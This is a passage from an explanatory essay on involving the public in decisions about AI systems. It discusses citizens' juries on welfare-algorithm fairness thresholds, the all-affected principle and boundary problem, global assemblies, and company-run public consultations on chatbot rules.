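Other philosophers doubt that AI needs more public participation. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, including that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, and that participation overlaps with existing institutions and uses scarce resources. Himmelreich would prefer to make ordinary government institutions more democratic.

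Amsterdam's welfare algorithm gives some support to the view that elected representatives should make these decisions. The city council had no vote on the pilot. An early vote would have been very easy to arrange and would have given the decision to people whom residents could remove from office. But councillors would have had little time to compare four fairness measures, so they might still have wanted a jury to do it.

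In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means, and much of the dispute with Himmelreich may depend on the definition. Involving the public in every stage of AI development would be enormously expensive, while a jury on one contested threshold costs about as much as a single employee for a year.

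### Advice, binding verdicts and cover

How much authority the jurors need depends on how their verdict is used. If they advise an elected council, they need very little. Fishkin's argument is enough in that case, because the verdict is evidence about informed opinion that councillors can weigh against other evidence. Voters can remove the councillors, but claimants make up only 2% of the adults in the welfare office's city and are unlikely to swing an election, so they would still need a way to appeal.

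Lafont's objection is strongest when a verdict binds an agency, since she opposes giving a mini-public power that bypasses other citizens. For most software, though, an official or vendor would otherwise choose the threshold, and the public has no better reason to expect them to share its values than to expect jurors to. The official does at least answer to someone voters elected. A binding jury is therefore easier to defend if the elected council has authorised it in advance, limited what it can decide and kept the power to reverse its verdict.

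None of these arguments helps an agency that uses a jury as cover for a decision it has already made. The jurors' opinion may still be good evidence about the options they saw, but the agency would have done the same after the opposite verdict. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* criticizes mini-publics more broadly. It argues that democratic legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from the authorities, and that mini-publics can weaken that demand because they are so useful to the authorities.

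For the paper *Why Deliberate?* (2003), Parkinson interviewed 26 people about public involvement in Britain's National Health Service, including managers, organisers and witnesses from two citizens' juries. According to the paper, juries appealed to managers partly because using them made decisions look legitimate. The health authorities that commissioned most juries were unelected and often faced criticism for not answering to the public.

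One of the juries met in Leicester in March 2000. After four years of planning with hospital specialists, the local health authority had proposed to limit Glenfield Hospital to planned care and move its acute services elsewhere. Residents had donated heavily to Glenfield's heart and breast care units, and at least 150,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The authority then commissioned a jury, which agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care but chose Leicester General instead. The authority accepted the jury's choice, and the protesters were delighted.

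A manager told Parkinson that the jury could be seen as "a way out for us in a particular messy situation". The jury did change which hospital lost its acute services, but it left intact the authority's main idea, a separate site for planned care. A jury on the welfare threshold could likewise offer a way out to an office that mainly wanted to keep its software, even if the jury changed the threshold.

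The Leicester jury carried more weight with the authority than the petition did, though far more people had signed the petition. Jurors had heard the arguments, and most people who signed probably had not. But the campaigners could take part only as witnesses or on the steering group, so they never had to work through the problem with their opponents. Parkinson thinks this helps a jury reach a decision at the expense of the wider public debate. In Belfast, where the other jury met, an official worried instead that jurors answered to nobody and might leave the health board to take the blame for the jury's decision.

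### Whether the losers accept the result

The delight of Leicester's protesters is weak evidence of acceptance, because they got what they wanted. A better test is whether people accept a verdict that goes against them, which political scientists call losers' consent. There is little evidence on how people who did not take part in a mini-public respond to its verdict.

James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien surveyed people who had not taken part in a citizens' assembly. In Lafont's account of the results, respondents were more willing to accept the outcome if they thought the participants were like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents liked it. Having ordinary citizens take part was not sufficient, because respondents also wanted enough participants who shared the characteristic that mattered for the issue, as well as people from the opposing camp. For a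 welfare jury, this suggests that a panel matching the city in age and sex would not satisfy claimants unless it included claimants. Lafont points out that the survey did not establish what respondents meant by "like me".

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how 181 paid online participants in the United States reacted to losing a group decision. The experiment did not involve a jury. Participants voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, and then saw a simulated group decision that always went against them. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to first have a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI program about their lives and opinions. In a separate random assignment, about half saw a display of other people's predicted positions, where they could read and hear those people explain their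 experiences.

| Effect of the display on people who had no interview | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their own input mattered | 0.29 |

The first two effects are large. The other two fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, including willingness to abide by a decision, which matters most to an agency. The display did not noticeably change people's support for the proposals, so it seems to have made them more content to lose without persuading them that they were wrong.

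The interview made people feel more heard, but the display raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and took losing harder. Claimants who testify to a jury and lose might react the same way. In follow-up conversations, several participants also rejected majority support as an explanation. One said it was "not a reason" because it did not show whether the proposal would be good for business.

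The results apply only loosely to juries. Participants had voted themselves, so they were not outsiders, and the outcome had no real consequences. They did not discuss the issues with each other or hear from experts. People in the comparison group saw little more than the result, so almost any explanation might have seemed good by comparison. The welfare office could run a closer test by telling 500 claimants only what the jury had decided and sending another 500 the jurors' reasons as well. If the reasons raised acceptance from 40% to 50%, the office would have about a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

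The most worrying feature of the experiment is that the researchers picked the people each participant saw so that their average position matched a decision the participant opposed. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a group that opposed it, and opponents saw a group that supported it, yet trust still rose. An agency could use sincere, moving testimony in the same way to reconcile people to a threshold it had chosen before the jury met. Acceptance alone therefore doesn't show that a verdict deserves to be accepted. A claimant would need to be able to check who chose the testimony and whether the office would have acted on a different verdict.

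## When the affected population is dispersed, unknown or abroad

A claimant in group B at least lives in the city whose welfare office convened the jury, and can read the jurors' reasons and complain to a councillor. Many AI systems are used to assess people who have no such connection or recourse. A visa office may score applicants on another continent, and a company may train one model for users in dozens of countries. An organiser who wants to give these people a say must first decide who they are, and political theorists disagree about how to decide.

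### Who counts as affected

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini sets out the three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes all and only those whom the decision affects, the all-subjected principle those who have to obey it, and the affinity principle those who share national, social or cultural ties. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the first principle to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The all-affected principle seems well suited to disputes about algorithms, because a wrongful flag does the same harm whatever a person's nationality.

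The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on what is decided. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains this difficulty, which Robert Goodin raised in 2007. Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes, one that would change only Ann's situation and one that would change only Ben's. If only people whom the decision actually affects may take part, Ann should have decided alone if the first outcome wins, and Ben alone if the second does. Nobody can know who was entitled to take part until the decision is over. Voting on who may take part doesn't solve this boundary problem, since somebody would have to decide who may vote on that.

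Who is affected by a fairness setting depends on which setting is chosen, because the threshold determines who gets flagged. If the welfare office moved from Option 1 (equally reliable flags) to Option 2 (equal risk for honest people), 160 people in group A would no longer be flagged and 80 more people in group B would be. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any of the available options could affect. That works for two thresholds, but the number of people to include grows as options are added.

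| Options the jury may consider | People whose situation could depend on the choice |
|---|---|
| Option 1 or Option 2 | 240 claimants |
| The same, or random checks without software | All 2,000 claimants |
| The same, or more caseworkers paid for by local taxes | All 100,000 adults in the city |
| The same, or spending the money on something else | Potentially anyone |

Goodin accepts that the principle implies nearly every person alive should have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the best feasible approximation. Lagerspetz replies that the principle can't help with that search, because if everyone in the world ought to decide and can't, it doesn't follow that a country would be a better approximation than a town. Goodin's version can't draw boundaries, which is what people adopted the principle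 to do.

Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but lets a million others vote too. Goodin thinks the others, having nothing at stake, would vote at random and so cancel each other out. But random votes don't cancel exactly. The margin among a million random voters has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so if the affected people all agreed, the option they preferred would win about 84% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the option most of them preferred would win only 58% of the time. Lagerspetz's own objection is that people also vote out of prejudice, or to control how others live. If just 50.1% of the million voted against the affected people, that margin of 2,000 votes would defeat them even if they were unanimous.

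Falling back on the people who live nearby doesn't help either. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that physical closeness only ever stood in for four morally important features of people's interactions: their frequency, depth, breadth and certainty. Japan's border enclosed nearly all such interactions just before Commodore Perry arrived, but today a state can affect foreigners as strongly as its own residents.

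An organiser could use these four features to decide whom to look for first. A claimant whom the software scores every month has a more frequent, deeper and more certain connection with it than a taxpayer does. But Lagerspetz points out that if people's right to take part rests on their interests, it isn't obvious that they should have equal votes. Someone would have to judge how much each person has at stake, and the jurors may disagree about that.

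### Five ways to miss the people affected

Even an organiser who has settled who should take part may be unable to reach them. The reason differs from one system to another.

| Affected people | Where a citizens' jury fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few and scattered | The lottery seldom picks them | Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas |
| Unaware that a system judged them | They can't claim a reserved seat or offer to testify | Dutch parents whom the government profiled before 2019 |
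| Linked only by a pattern in the model | Nobody sets a quota for them or checks their error rate | Amsterdam applicants with many addresses on file |
| Outside the jurisdiction | Nobody invites them, and the agency doesn't answer to them | People applying for British visas |
| Future users, or people harmed indirectly | They can't attend, or nobody thinks of inviting them | People who first applied for welfare during Amsterdam's pilot |

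The Kansas programme could help 500 people over four months, in a county of about 600,000. A random jury of 24 would have about a 2% chance of including even one of them. A quota would help only if the organiser could find these people, and some might not want strangers to know they were at risk of jail.

If an organiser asks people whether software was used to assess them, those who never found out will answer no in good faith. A quota based on these answers would fill up with people who had found out, perhaps because they had a lawyer or knew a journalist. They could describe the investigation well but would be untypical of those who just paid a fine or gave up on a benefit.

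Suppose Amsterdam's model, which counted the addresses the city had on file, often wrongly flagged people who had moved several times and had once received benefits. These people would have no organisation or name for themselves, and they would probably never meet. Selecting one of them for the jury by chance wouldn't help much, because that juror wouldn't know the others existed. Amsterdam's analysts overlooked even full-time parents, who knew what they had in common.

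Until August 2020, Britain's Home Office used software that sorted visa applications by risk, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool after campaigners brought a legal challenge. A jury of British residents might have included applicants' relatives but not the applicants abroad. Those applicants also have a good claim to be included under the all-subjected principle, since the British state applied its rules to them. Goodin makes a similar argument about foreigners whom a state claims the right to prosecute for acts abroad, such as counterfeiting its currency. Even if the Home Office had invited applicants to a jury, the department would still have answered to ministers they could not vote out.

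Future people raise a different problem because they cannot be recruited at all. Lagerspetz therefore excludes them from the all-affected principle. Someone could speak for their interests, and that might improve the decision, but people take part through a representative only if they can authorise one. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, likewise treats beings who cannot take part as a separate problem, and mentions proxies as a way to represent them. Last year's welfare applicants are a reasonable proxy for next year's unless the economy or the rules change. People harmed indirectly are often easier to include. For example, a claimant's partner who goes without food money while the office investigates the claim can be invited, but appears in the office's data only as a household member, if at all.

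### Drawing jurors from the system's own records

An agency that scores people has to keep records of them, so an organiser can draw lots among the people in those records instead of all residents. The welfare office would run each option on last year's claims and list the people it would have treated differently. An independent organiser would then invite people at random from each list. This avoids part of Goodin's problem, because the organiser knows whom each option might affect before anybody chooses one.

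The lists would be short and incomplete. If the office wrote to all 240 people whose treatment depends on the two thresholds, and 4% accepted, a typical rate for mini-publics, it would get about ten volunteers. The office could identify the 80 people in group B whom only Option 2 would flag, but it couldn't tell which 60 of them are honest, because nobody has investigated their claims. Its records also leave out anyone who was too frightened of the office to apply.

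Sampling from an agency's records works best for people who are scattered, abroad or unaware that software has scored them. The invitation would reveal the scoring, which some agencies would rather avoid. A visa office, for example, has its applicants' contact details and could hold a jury online with interpreters. It would have to promise that taking part would not affect an application, and let an outside body keep the list of jurors so that applicants had some reason to believe the promise.

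An analyst can also search the records for groups that exist only as patterns in the data, but a careless search will find many false ones. Suppose the analyst turned each of the 15 features in Amsterdam's model into a yes-or-no question and compared error rates for every combination of two answers. The 105 pairs of features, with four combinations each, make 420 groups. At the usual 5% significance level, about 21 of them would look unusual by chance even if the software treated everyone alike. The analyst should search one half of the records and check any suspicious group in the other half before the organiser reserves a seat for it.

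### What advocates can add

Advocates such as welfare lawyers see many cases and can speak without risking their own benefits. They can also warn of harm that the people affected can't see. Hans de Zwart did this for migrant women in Amsterdam, none of whom could have detected that kind of bias from her own letter.

Advocates may not speak for the people they talk about. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) opens with the singer Bono, who said he represented many people in Africa who had no voice and had never asked him to represent them. An advocate for visa applicants may be in the same position. Jurors should ask how many applicants the advocate has dealt with and how those people came to ask for help, since applicants who find a lawyer may differ from those who don't. An advocate's testimony can show that a kind of harm occurs, but not how common it is or which trade-off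 most applicants would accept.

### Representing viewpoints instead of people

The political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that when an organiser can't assemble the people affected, a forum can represent discourses instead. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In a debate about welfare software, one discourse might treat claimants as people with rights and officials as a threat, while another might treat claimants as a risk to public money. An issue usually has only a few discourses, so a group of 15 to 20 could include them all.

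One way to find them is Q methodology:

1. Researchers collect statements from ordinary sources such as letters to newspapers and recorded discussions, and select 35 to 60 of them. One might be "A wrongful investigation is worse than a missed faulty claim".
2. Perhaps several hundred people sort the statements from those they agree with most to those they agree with least.
3. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising correlations, groups similar ways of sorting. The researchers interpret each group as a discourse.
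4. They calculate how closely each person's sorting matches each discourse, and invite people who match one especially well.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. One, "chastened democracy", still supported democracy despite its failures there. The person closest to it was a public relations manager, who scored 70 out of a possible 100. Another discourse favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The people closest to it were a student and a construction worker, each scoring 60, and the construction worker said he didn't care about politics. Quotas for age or occupation would probably not have picked these people for their opinions.

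Each discourse gets representatives however many people share it, because the aim is to expose a proposal to criticism from every side. Votes in such a forum are therefore weak evidence of public opinion. If four discourses had five seats each, the forum could vote 15 to 5 against a view that 70% of people held. Dryzek and Niemeyer leave the voting rule open but reject giving representatives a veto over decisions that affect their discourse.

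They also concede that social scientists, not the people represented, would choose the representatives. To reduce this problem, they suggest asking the people closest to a discourse to pick their own representative, and describing each discourse in plain language so participants can check it. Representatives could still change their minds, but would have to explain why in terms that made sense within the discourse they came to represent. On one citizens' jury, people who had tried to calm the fears of both sides in an environmental dispute moved towards protecting nature, and could justify the change in their original terms.

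A jury on visa software could use this approach to hear the main views among applicants without holding an election on several continents. But a British student who shares an applicant's outlook has never had a job or marriage depend on a visa decision. Dryzek and Niemeyer also acknowledge that the view of Africa they associate with Bono may be only weakly present in Africa. An organiser should therefore look for discourses among actual applicants and recruit the representatives from that group too. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss an earlier proposal for a "tribune for non-citizens", who would speak for foreigners inside a national government, but they expect the most resistance from the countries that most need one.

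### Linked local assemblies and global assemblies

Local meetings can reach people who would never join a formal jury. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which need progressively more preparation. For the visa tool, community groups in the ten countries with the most applicants could each hold an assembly and send its testimony and proposed options to a joint meeting. If the groups recruited their own members, however, their combined votes would not show what applicants in general think.

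A global assembly tries to solve this by drawing members from the whole world. The first met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks in late 2021 to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the map. They looked near each point for a community host, such as a library, faith group or sports club, to recruit four to six candidates. A second lottery chose 100 members from the 675 candidates to match the world's population by sex, age, education, location and attitude to climate change. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 60 members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and that 70 lived on ten dollars a day or less.

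Few political bodies have resembled humanity as closely as the Global Assembly did. But Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that its members were chosen less randomly than it seemed. Hosts were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from themselves, but some chose friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. They had little time, and the pandemic often ruled out knocking on doors. One Latin American host said that stopping strangers in the street was too dangerous. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach random people about a political event.

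The lottery also missed some of the places that climate change harms most, including Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands. Such gaps were likely because a country with 0.14% of the world's population, such as the Dominican Republic, has only about a 13% chance of getting at least one of 100 points. The Dominican Republic did get one. The organisers hope eventually to use 1,000 points, which would raise the chance for a country of that size to about 75%.

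Curato and colleagues interviewed participants, analysed recordings and transcripts, and found that members' views varied less than their backgrounds. About a third of the members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody denied climate change in the discussions the evaluators analysed. Deep criticism of capitalism was also missing. The evaluators suggest that the expert committee may have contributed, because it favoured steps the world could take within five years. Some members saw the assembly as a class with the facilitators as teachers, and the experts appeared in recorded videos, which left little chance to question them. A global assembly on AI could also end up with a narrow range of views if its experts came mostly from AI companies.

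A second assembly, on food and climate, followed in 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that its 105 members, from more than 60 countries and again with community hosts, agreed on 22 "Calls to Action". They considered who would gain and lose from each approach and how to limit the harm, much as a jury on bias has to. One member later took the discussion home to her village in Uganda.

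Neither assembly's method would work well for finding the people affected by a particular AI system. If a visa system processed three million people a year out of the world's eight billion, a random assembly of 100 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. A global assembly could say what standards foreigners are owed in general, but a jury drawn from the visa office's records would be better placed to judge a particular threshold.

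### Models used across borders

General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, make the boundary problem worse because many organisations use the same model for different tasks. A school in Kenya, an employer in Poland and a hospital in Brazil may all depend on choices that one American company made when training its model. The people affected include those who may never use the model but whom it describes or assesses for someone else.

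Not all these choices need a worldwide decision. Lagerspetz notes that even supporters of global democracy would reserve it for a few truly global questions. The Polish employer could convene a local jury on how to rank applicants. The developer would still have to decide whether the model should avoid judging people by their names, because that choice affects every employer who uses the model.

Companies have mostly designed their own ways to consult the public about such choices. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles it used to train an experimental model. In a standard test of stereotypes, this model showed less bias across nine social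 categories than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The public's statements changed a model, which few citizens' juries on AI have done. But the participants heard no witnesses and held no discussions, and they voted on general principles rather than choosing between errors that would affect different groups. People outside the United States had no part in writing rules that might apply to them.

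Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on larger forums in which people did discuss the issues. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries considered bullying in virtual reality in late 2022, and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered chatbots in 2023. The second forum had nearly 400 people per country, enough to estimate informed opinion in each to within about five percentage points. A minority making up 1% of a country would have had about four members in that country's sample, too few to learn much about its views. Meta chose the topics and was free to ignore the results.

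Other companies have since tried similar exercises. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, compared the rankings with its published rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Stanford's lab also began a forum on AI agents that year with several companies, including Meta. Involving several companies makes it harder for one of them to design a forum around its own product, but companies still help set the questions.

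The 2026 Noema essay *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation, because their chatbots could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a single week. A deliberation that large would include members of very small groups, but it would miss people without access to a chatbot. A company that asks whether its own product treats people fairly also has an interest in the answer. And a person answering a chatbot alone has no chance to hear from someone whom the preferred option would harm.

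### The Citizens' Track on AI

Several research and campaign groups want to connect public deliberation to international talks instead. They published a white paper on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* says that communities around the world would hold assemblies on AI, and international bodies would create "docking points" in their procedures to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. Funders would pay for the local meetings, the institutions that link them and some deliberation across borders.

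For people abroad, this has an advantage over a single assembly of 100, because a community can raise a problem without waiting for a lottery to select one of its members. A village where many families have been refused visas could describe what happened to them. The plan would do less for people who don't know that software judged them, or who are linked only by a pattern in a model, since they have no reason to organise a meeting about it.

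It is also unclear which institution the assemblies would feed into. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue an important attempt to bring different parties together, but it is a forum for discussion and sets no rules for any AI system. The first Global Assembly had a similar problem when it fed into the COP26 climate conference. Curato and colleagues found that it drew attention to a new form of decision-making but struggled to influence negotiations and policy. An assembly that reported to the visa office, which would have a duty to reply, might do more for applicants than one that reported to the UN.

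In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign's supporters hope to use the next UN Dialogue and an AI summit in Switzerland, both in 2027. It won't be clear until the assemblies meet whether they attract people whom AI systems have harmed or mainly people who already work on AI policy.

### Landemore's global assembly

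Hélène Landemore, who defends lotteries as an equal way to share power, wants a global assembly with a more specific job. An earlier version of her proposal, described by Democracy Without Borders, would have added a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replaced the appointed members with one. In Fortune (2023), she and her co-authors, including Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's cyber ambassador, wanted the UN to commission deliberations on AI, designed with help from leaders in AI and public participation and from former citizens' assembly members from richer and poorer countries.

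The latest version is meant to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), again written with Tang, concerns how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. It compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. If a share of the stag were worth three hares, a hunter should stay if there is more than a one-in-three chance that all the others will. Landemore and Tang therefore think rivals need assurance more than they need a world government. Independent evaluators would check what the companies were doing, and a witness trusted by all sides would vouch for it. As that witness, Landemore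 and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity.

Companies and governments would have to believe what the assembly told them, and that may be difficult. If the assembly used the 2021 method, 18 of its 100 members would come from China, and the US government might doubt that they could speak freely. The Chinese government could have similar doubts about an assembly that American foundations paid for. Lafont's objection to obeying a mini-public would also apply to billions of people who had never heard of the assembly.

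An early verdict might also do lasting damage. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on an effective altruism forum, compares a world assembly on AI with an imaginary one on climate in the early 1970s. The climate assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a distant problem, and politicians could have quoted that conclusion for decades. Setting a fixed date for a second assembly, with new members and evidence, would reduce this risk.

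A global assembly might do better with narrower tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. For bias across borders, a global assembly could similarly decide, for example, that no country should run visa software without measuring wrongful refusals for each nationality and publishing the results. Juries drawn from each country's applicants could then consider how large a difference between nationalities to allow.
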